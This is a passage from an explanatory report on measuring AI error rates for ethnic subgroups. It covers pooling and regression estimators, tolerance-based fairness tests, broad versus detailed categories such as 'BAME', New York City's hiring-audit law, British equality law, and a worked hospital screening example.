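1. Calculate the sampling error of the subgroup's own rate. Here s is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 50), or 5.7 points, so s² is 32.
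2. Estimate the true spread between subgroups, τ, by subtracting the chance variation as above. Say it is 4 points, so τ² is 16.
3. Calculate the weight on the subgroup's own data, τ²/(τ² + s²) = 16/(16 + 32), or one third.
4. Move that fraction of the way from the broad group's rate to the subgroup's own: 8% + ⅓ × (20% − 8%) = 12%.

The weight grows with the number of cases. If the system had missed 80 of 400 cases, s² would be 4, the weight would be 80%, and the estimate would be 17.6%.

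This usually improves the estimates on average, but it can hide the outlier the evaluator is looking for. In the earlier example, nine subgroups have a true rate of 8% and one has a true rate of 20%. The standard deviation of these ten rates is 3.8 points, so an evaluator could easily arrive at a τ of about 4. With 50 cases, the outlier's estimate would then be about 12%. The formula treats the spread as a feature of all ten subgroups, but one subgroup causes all of it. Estimates for the other nine improve because their chance errors shrink, but the tenth subgroup's problem looks much smaller than it is.

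The margin of error may not show that a pooled estimate is wrong. The estimate's standard error is √(τ²s²/(τ² + s²)), or 3.3 points here, which gives a range of about 6% to 18%. That range excludes the true rate of 20%, while the range from the subgroup's own data, 9% to 31%, includes it.

The result also depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from a few subgroups:

| True spread between subgroups (τ) | Weight on the subgroup's own data | Estimate |
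|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11% | 9.3% |
| 4 points | 33% | 12% |
| 8 points | 67% | 16% |

If the estimate of τ is zero, every subgroup's estimated rate equals the broad group's rate. A reader could mistake this for proof that the system works equally well for all of them.

The estimate also depends on how s is calculated. When a system misses none of a subgroup's 10 cases, the simple formula gives an s of zero, which puts all the weight on those 10 cases. To avoid this, Herlihy and colleagues estimate the variability of a single case from all the groups together and divide it by each group's size. In the worked example, calculating s from the broad group's 8% would raise the weight to about one half and the estimate to 14%.

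An evaluator who reports a pooled estimate should therefore also report the raw count (10 of 50) with its own range, the weight, the value of τ, and the results for other plausible values of τ. Readers can then see that the 12% estimate is based mostly on data about people outside the subgroup.

### Regression and data from elsewhere

Simple partial pooling moves every subgroup's estimate towards the same average. The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues can use data from other groups more selectively. To estimate the error rate for Somali women over 60, for example, it could use results for other Somalis, other women and other people over 60, as well as facts such as how often the patients had been in hospital. The regression also includes a separate term for each exact combination of characteristics, so it can represent any pattern of error rates. A penalty on large terms limits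 how closely it fits chance variation, and the method sets the penalty's strength by testing predictions on held-back data.

The researchers tried this on the diabetes data, repeatedly drawing 5,000 hospital admissions from about 74,000 and comparing the estimates with the rates in the full set. In one sample, 8 of the 32 groups had fewer than 10 patients. The regression was considerably more accurate than separate estimates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its margins were up to 20% narrower and contained the true rate about as often as they should. Simple partial pooling was about as accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate its margins for this purpose. An earlier method, model-based metrics, gave the narrowest margins, but they contained the true rate much too rarely.

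*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a hierarchical model that estimates separately how much error rates vary by each attribute, such as race or age, and by combinations of attributes. It can also use results from other organisations that have bought the same system. These organisations need to share only each group's average error and size, plus a measure of how variable the errors are, so a hospital with 20 Somali patients could draw on other hospitals' results without seeing their patient records.

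In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian data and evaluated it in 50 other US states and territories. Using results from all 50 typically halved the error of the estimates and improved them in 48 places. But on speech recordings from a single source, *SureMap* did about as well as an older method, and it lost its advantage when a few cases had extremely large errors. The researchers warn that their estimates are biased towards showing less disparity and that users should always examine the margins.

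The tests of both methods measure the average accuracy of the estimates across groups. A method can therefore do well while badly underestimating the rate of one outlier, which is a problem for anyone looking for a badly served subgroup. Khodak and colleagues also left groups with fewer than 40 cases out of their reference data, so their results provide little evidence about the smallest groups.

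Patients whose true outcome is unknown can also provide information. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) uses the scores of several models to estimate how likely each outcome is, then fills in the missing outcomes with those probabilities. For predictions of critical outcomes in emergency records from the Boston hospital, this made the error of estimates by race 2.6 times smaller than using known outcomes alone.

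The accuracy of the filled-in outcomes depends on the assumed relationship between scores and outcomes. That relationship can differ between subgroups, as it did in Boston, so a method that applied one relationship to everyone could hide the errors the evaluator wanted to measure. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that an earlier method of this kind can give very precise but biased results for subgroups when its assumptions fail, and proposes a method that avoids those assumptions.

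### Guarantees for many subgroups at once

An evaluator may want limits that hold, with 95% confidence, for every subgroup on a list at once. Cherian and Candès calculate such limits with a bootstrap that tracks the largest deviation across all subgroups. Their first version gave limits too wide to be useful for all but the largest groups. They fixed this by scaling the deviations according to group size, which made the limits slightly wider for the largest groups.

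The simultaneous guarantee works only down to a minimum subgroup size, set at 1% of the data in one example. Below that size, the margin of error widens much faster. Under the paper's formula, a subgroup with 0.3% of the data gets a margin about six times as wide as it would under normal scaling. Somalis would make up about that share of a random sample of England and Wales, so they would still need to be oversampled.

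Most tests ask whether a gap is exactly zero, although a very large sample can make even a trivial gap significant. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test instead whether it exceeds a tolerance that the evaluator sets in advance. They calculate a lower limit for the gap and compare it with the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and the comparison group's rate treated as exact, a simple approximation gives these results:

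| Subgroup | Missed | Comparison rate | Gap | Lower limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 24 of 100 | 6% | 18 points | 11 points | The gap exceeds the tolerance |
| The pooling example | 10 of 50 | 8% | 12 points | 3 points | There is a gap, but it may be within the tolerance |

Tang and colleagues show that this test can be combined with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when the groups don't overlap. Their proof therefore doesn't cover a list that includes both Somalis and Somali women. It also assumes large samples, so the result may not hold for a subgroup with a dozen cases.

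For early warnings, Tang and colleagues offer more sensitive tests that accept more false alarms. At their suggested settings, the most sensitive test has a 12.6% chance of flagging a subgroup whose gap exactly equals the tolerance, compared with 5% for the strict test. It also flags about 5% of subgroups with smaller gaps, even those with no gap, because part of its statistic compares two random halves of the same subgroup. A flag from this test is a reason to collect more cases, but Tang and colleagues warn against treating it as formal proof of a violation.

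*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the same idea into a score called significant excess, which is the part of a gap that exceeds its margin. Subgroup C has a gap of 18 points and a margin of 8.4, so its excess is 9.6 points. If the system misses 3 of 10 cases in a subgroup and 6% in the comparison group, the gap is 24 points but the margin is 28, so the excess is zero.

A subgroup with no gap would also score zero, so an evaluator should list subgroups like the one with 10 cases as unresolved. The score also creates a bad incentive, because a company could lower its average excess by testing fewer people, which widens the margins. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) addresses this incentive with metrics that encourage evaluators to gather more data. One simple way to do this is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a subgroup passes only if the upper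 limit of its gap is below the tolerance. The subgroup with 10 cases would then fail until the company had tested more of its members.

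## Reporting the results and deciding when a broad group is enough

When an evaluator has error rates for both broad groups and their subgroups, most of the good arguments for publishing only the broad rates actually support publishing both.

### The case for broad groups

Discrimination often depends on how a person looks to strangers. Webber (2020) argues in *COVID-19 and race* that a police officer killed George Floyd because the officer perceived him as Black, not because of how Floyd identified himself. If decision makers react only to skin colour, dividing Black people by national origin leaves weaker evidence of the same pattern in each smaller group.

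But the broad group on a form can differ from the group a stranger perceives. People who tick "White and Black African" count as Mixed in British statistics, although an employer may see them as Black. Hanna and colleagues warn that researchers may underreport disparities if their measure of race doesn't match the process they are studying. This is a reason to record perceived race as well, at least for decisions that depend on appearance.

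Broad groups also give steadier comparisons over time. The Race Disparity Unit's *Ethnicity data* (2020), a British government analysis, reports that the share of people from the Mixed White and Asian group who had been victims of crime fell from 28.6% one year to 12.2% the next. The survey included few people from this group, so chance could explain much of that fall.

A statistically stable figure can still mislead. In the invented example, the broad group's miss rate doubled between two hospitals because the mix of patients was different. An evaluator with subgroup rates can correct for this by applying the same weights everywhere. With the original weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the second hospital's rate is 7.2% again, which correctly indicates that the system hasn't changed. The definitions of broad groups can also change. The British census counted Chinese people under "Other" in 2001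 and under "Asian" in 2011.

Finally, a broad group lets people with a shared problem make a common claim. Suppose a system misses 10 of 100 true cases in each of five subgroups, and 60 of 1,000 in the comparison group. Each subgroup's miss rate is 4 percentage points higher than the comparison group's, with a margin of error of 6 points, so no subgroup could prove a disadvantage alone. Together they have 50 misses in 500 cases. The gap is still 4 points, but the margin of error falls to 3, which is enough to show that the system serves them worse.

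A common claim works well when the subgroups share the problem, but otherwise an institution can satisfy it by helping only some of them. Webber, whose firm classifies people by their names, estimated that Tamils made up 0.5% of patients and 1.4% of staff at a London hospital in 2010, while Bangladeshis made up 2.2% of patients and 0.7% of staff. The hospital could have met a target for Asian staff without hiring any more Bangladeshis.

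### The dispute over "BAME"

Similar arguments came up in Britain over an even broader label, "BAME", which stands for Black, Asian and minority ethnic. Aspinall (2021), in *BAME (black, Asian and minority ethnic)*, dates the shorter "BME" to the early 1980s. By 2020 "BAME" was so familiar that a Public Health England report on COVID-19 used it 217 times, spelling out the acronym but not otherwise defining it.

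Inclusive Employers' *‘BAME’*, an article from a consultancy, defends the label as an umbrella term that was never meant to describe individuals. It argues that organisations need such a term for shared initiatives and headline statistics, as long as they then go into the detail. Webber traces Britain's five or six broad categories to surveys that were too small for finer ones. A survey of 40,000 people includes too few Albanians or Filipinos to analyse, but the 15 million records in England's hospital statistics include plenty. Many AI test sets are closer in size to the survey than to the hospital records.

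Official statistics often reported only headline figures. The Race Disparity Unit found more than 30 pages on the government's ethnicity website that compared only two groups, such as White people and everyone else. In 2019, 77.5% of White people of working age had a job, compared with 66.2% of everyone else. But the second figure included both Indians, at 75.7%, and Pakistanis and Bangladeshis, at 56.1%, so the comparison greatly overstated the gap for Indians and understated it for Pakistanis and Bangladeshis.

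The label also left out White minorities, some of whom were doing very badly. Only 6% of Gypsy and Roma pupils got a strong pass in English and maths at GCSE in 2019, compared with 42.5% of White British pupils.

According to the UK government's *Writing about ethnicity*, the Commission on Race and Ethnic Disparities recommended in March 2021 that the government stop using the term "BAME", and a report on COVID-19 that December recommended referring to ethnic minority groups individually. In research for the government, people from ethnic minorities were three times as likely to agree as to disagree that the term was unhelpful. The NHS Race and Health Observatory (2021) warned that crude collective terms can lead to "broad brush policy decisions".

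The government now uses "ethnic minorities" to mean everyone except the White British. The term includes the White minorities that "BAME" left out, but a single employment rate for all ethnic minorities would hide just as much as one for "BAME" people. The Office for Equality and Opportunity's *Standards for ethnicity data* (2023) makes a more useful change. It recommends that public bodies avoid two-way comparisons and report detailed groups whenever the data allow. Public bodies may merge groups when the detailed figures are unreliable, but should then note that the merged figure can hide differences.

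### New York City's hiring law

Another reason to use broad groups is that the law may require them. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. Auditors use the sex categories and the seven racial and ethnic categories on a federal employment form, separately and in combination. For each category, they calculate the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool moves forward. They then divide it by the rate of the most selected category to get the impact ratio. For tools that only score applicants, they use the share who score above the median in place of the selection rate. Under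 an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of adverse impact.

In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.84. Suppose that 40 of the Black applicants were Somali and the tool selected only eight of them. The ratio for Somali applicants would be 0.39, but the auditor could publish only the 0.84 and still comply with the rule.

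Selection rates don't measure how often a tool wrongly rejects people, and the auditor doesn't have to find out which rejected applicants could have done the job. A tool could therefore select equal shares of two groups while rejecting a much larger share of the qualified applicants in one of them.

Auditors may also leave out the impact ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, although they must justify this and still publish the category's selection rate and number of applicants. Ratios for small categories are erratic. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. If the tool had selected eight of these 17 women instead of seven, the ratio would have been 0.90. But a minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage for deciding which categories are too small. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave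 out the ratio for a category of 1,900 people. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, a category of four men is large enough to require one.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits published under the law. Auditors often used the 2% exception to omit ratios for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Nearly all the audits covered only the categories the law requires, and 83% were missing race or sex data for some applicants.

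To show how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all the unlabelled applicants belonged to a single group. In the city's example, 250 applicants had no known race or sex. If all of them were Black, the tool selected between 170 and 420 of 640 Black applicants, and the ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8, compared with 28% when the researchers assumed that the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones.

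An employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool. The department explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no particular action after an audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Auditors may add subgroups, because the required calculations are only a minimum. But they may not use software to guess applicants' race, so they would have to get subgroup labels from the applicants. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York State's Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective".

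### Racial groups in British law

British law gives less support to treating broad groups as enough. Under the *Equality Act 2010*, race includes colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, and a racial group can contain several racial groups. Queen Mary University of London gives Black Britons as an example. Black people, Black Africans and Somalis can therefore each be a racial group, and one person can belong to all three.

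Legal protection is less certain for subgroups within a nationality. Acas, a public body that advises on employment, notes in *The law on race discrimination* that an ethnic group's protection can depend on whether the courts have recognised the group. Somalis can rely on their national origin, but Hausa speakers from Nigeria might first have to show that they are an ethnic group.

The definition matters most for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an organisation applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people of one racial group at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. If a hospital's system missed far more disease in Somali patients than in others, a Somali patient could try to claim indirect discrimination even if the results for Black patients as a whole looked normal.

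However, the definition doesn't specify which racial groups to test, how many cases to use or how large a gap is acceptable. An evaluator could test "Black" patients only as a single group without contradicting it, and the hospital would learn that the Somali patients were disadvantaged only when one of them complained.

The Act also has a section on direct discrimination because of a combination of two characteristics, such as race and sex, but it was still not in force in April 2026. An evaluator who tested race and sex only separately for that reason could miss a problem like the one in the police face recognition tests, where Black women had far more false matches than Black men.

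### What to put in the report

The Office for Equality and Opportunity wrote its standards for government statistics, but most of them suit AI evaluation too. Together with the problems of labelling and measurement, they suggest that a report should include:

- the result for each broad group beside the results for its subgroups, with a list of which subgroups belong to it
- the number of people, true cases and errors behind each rate, and an interval
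- the composition of the test set and of the population that the system will serve
- the source of the labels, including the exact question, the share that came from proxies and the share that were missing
- the names of any subgroups that the evaluator didn't test or tested on too few cases
- the comparison group and the reason for choosing it
- results before and after adjustment for age or other relevant differences

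The choice of comparison group can change the size of a gap. The Office for Equality and Opportunity considers the total population the most neutral choice, but the total includes the group under study. In the invented example, C's miss rate is 16.8 points above that of the whole broad group and 18.7 points above that of A and B combined.

The office also advises analysts, in most cases, to leave out people who don't state their ethnicity. An AI evaluation should instead report them in a separate row, because the system may make more errors for them and readers need their numbers to judge how wrong the other rates could be.

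Evaluators also have to distinguish "no difference found" from "not measured". Gerchick and colleagues describe a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't appear to state how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Evaluators can prevent such claims by writing "no difference found" only next to the largest gap that the data can't rule out.

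### The entry for A, B and C

The invented example might look like this in a finished report. This version adds a comparison group of 1,000 true cases, 50 patients who gave no ethnic group, and a subgroup G, whose members live near the hospital but are missing from the test set. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Group | Missed | False negative rate | Gap from comparison group, in points | Finding |
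|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 60 of 1,000 | 6.0% (4.5% to 7.5%) | | |
| Broad group (A, B and C) | 72 of 1,000 | 7.2% (5.6% to 8.8%) | 1.2 (−1.0 to 3.4) | No difference found, but the average hides C |
| A | 30 of 600 | 5.0% (3.3% to 6.7%) | −1.0 (−3.3 to 1.3) | No difference found; a gap above 1.3 points is unlikely |
| B | 18 of 300 | 6.0% (3.3% to 8.7%) | 0.0 (−3.1 to 3.1) | No difference found; a gap above 3.1 points is unlikely |
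| C | 24 of 100 | 24% (16% to 32%) | 18 (9.5 to 26.5) | Clearly higher, but the size of the gap is uncertain |
| No group stated | 5 of 50 | 10% (2% to 18%) | 4 (−4 to 12) | Too few cases to tell |
| G | No cases | | | Not measured |

An evaluator who published only the first two rows would have reported no significant difference. A complete report would also need a similar table for false positives, because a system that rarely misses disease in a subgroup may still raise many false alarms there.

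The 50 unlabelled patients can't account for the result for C. Even if C included all 45 whom the system correctly flagged and none of the five it missed, the system would still have missed 24 of C's 145 patients, or 17%.

Age might explain part of the gap. Suppose the patients' ages were as follows:

| | C, missed | Comparison group, missed |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 21 of 70 (30%) | 39 of 300 (13%) |
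| Under 60 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 21 of 700 (3%) |

To adjust for age, the evaluator calculates what C's rate would be if its patients had the same mix of ages as the comparison group:

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%.

Adjusting for age cuts the gap from 18 points to 10, so C's older population accounts for 8 points of it. The margin of error is still about 8 points, so the remaining gap could be as small as 2. The report should give both rates, because the system did miss 24% of C's patients and the adjusted 16% only helps to explain why. The UK government's style guide has a standard sentence warning readers that age-adjusted figures are not the actual percentages.

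### Deciding what to do about C

The hospital could collect more data, look for the cause or limit how it uses the system. Another 300 true cases from C would roughly halve the margin of error, from 8 points to 4, but the hospital may not need them before it acts. Even if the real gap is only 9.5 points, the system misses cases in C about two and a half times as often as in the comparison group. If the hospital had decided in advance that a gap of 5 points was unacceptable, it already has enough evidence to act. The extra cases would be more useful for checking whether a fix had worked.

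In the age table, the system misses more disease in older patients of both groups, perhaps because cataracts make their photographs cloudy. The hospital could next compare image quality to see whether it explains the gap between the groups. If cloudy images explained the whole gap, a better camera might help more than retraining the system on patients from C. If C's patients still had a higher miss rate with equally clear photographs, the developer would need to look at the system itself.

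In the meantime, the hospital could ask a specialist to read every photograph from C that the system doesn't flag. This would require a reliable ethnic label for each patient and a legal basis for using those labels in care, which the rule on equality monitoring doesn't provide. If cloudy images turned out to be the main cause, the specialist could instead read all the cloudy photographs. This wouldn't need ethnic labels and would also help older patients in the other groups.

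The hospital would be justified in withdrawing the system for C's patients only if they had a better alternative. A system that detects 76% of cases may still be better than a long wait for a specialist, so the hospital should compare it with the care these patients would otherwise get.

The hospital first needs more data on G and on the patients who gave no group. It has no evidence that the system fails these patients, but it shouldn't tell them that the system has passed a fairness test.

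### When the broad result is enough

A broad result is enough when the subgroups have been measured and differ too little to matter. The hospital could combine A and B in a summary, with a miss rate of 48 in 900, or 5.3%. Their miss rates differ by 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so a gap of more than about 4 points is unlikely. Adding C to the combined figure would hide the main finding.

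The broad group can also be right when the question is about the group itself, such as whether a camera operator stops more people who look Black. The evaluator should then use perceived race.

Evaluators often have too few cases to report separate results for subgroups. Publishing only the broad group's rate is then reasonable, provided that the report lists the subgroups as not measured and nobody uses the broad rate as evidence that the system works for each of them.
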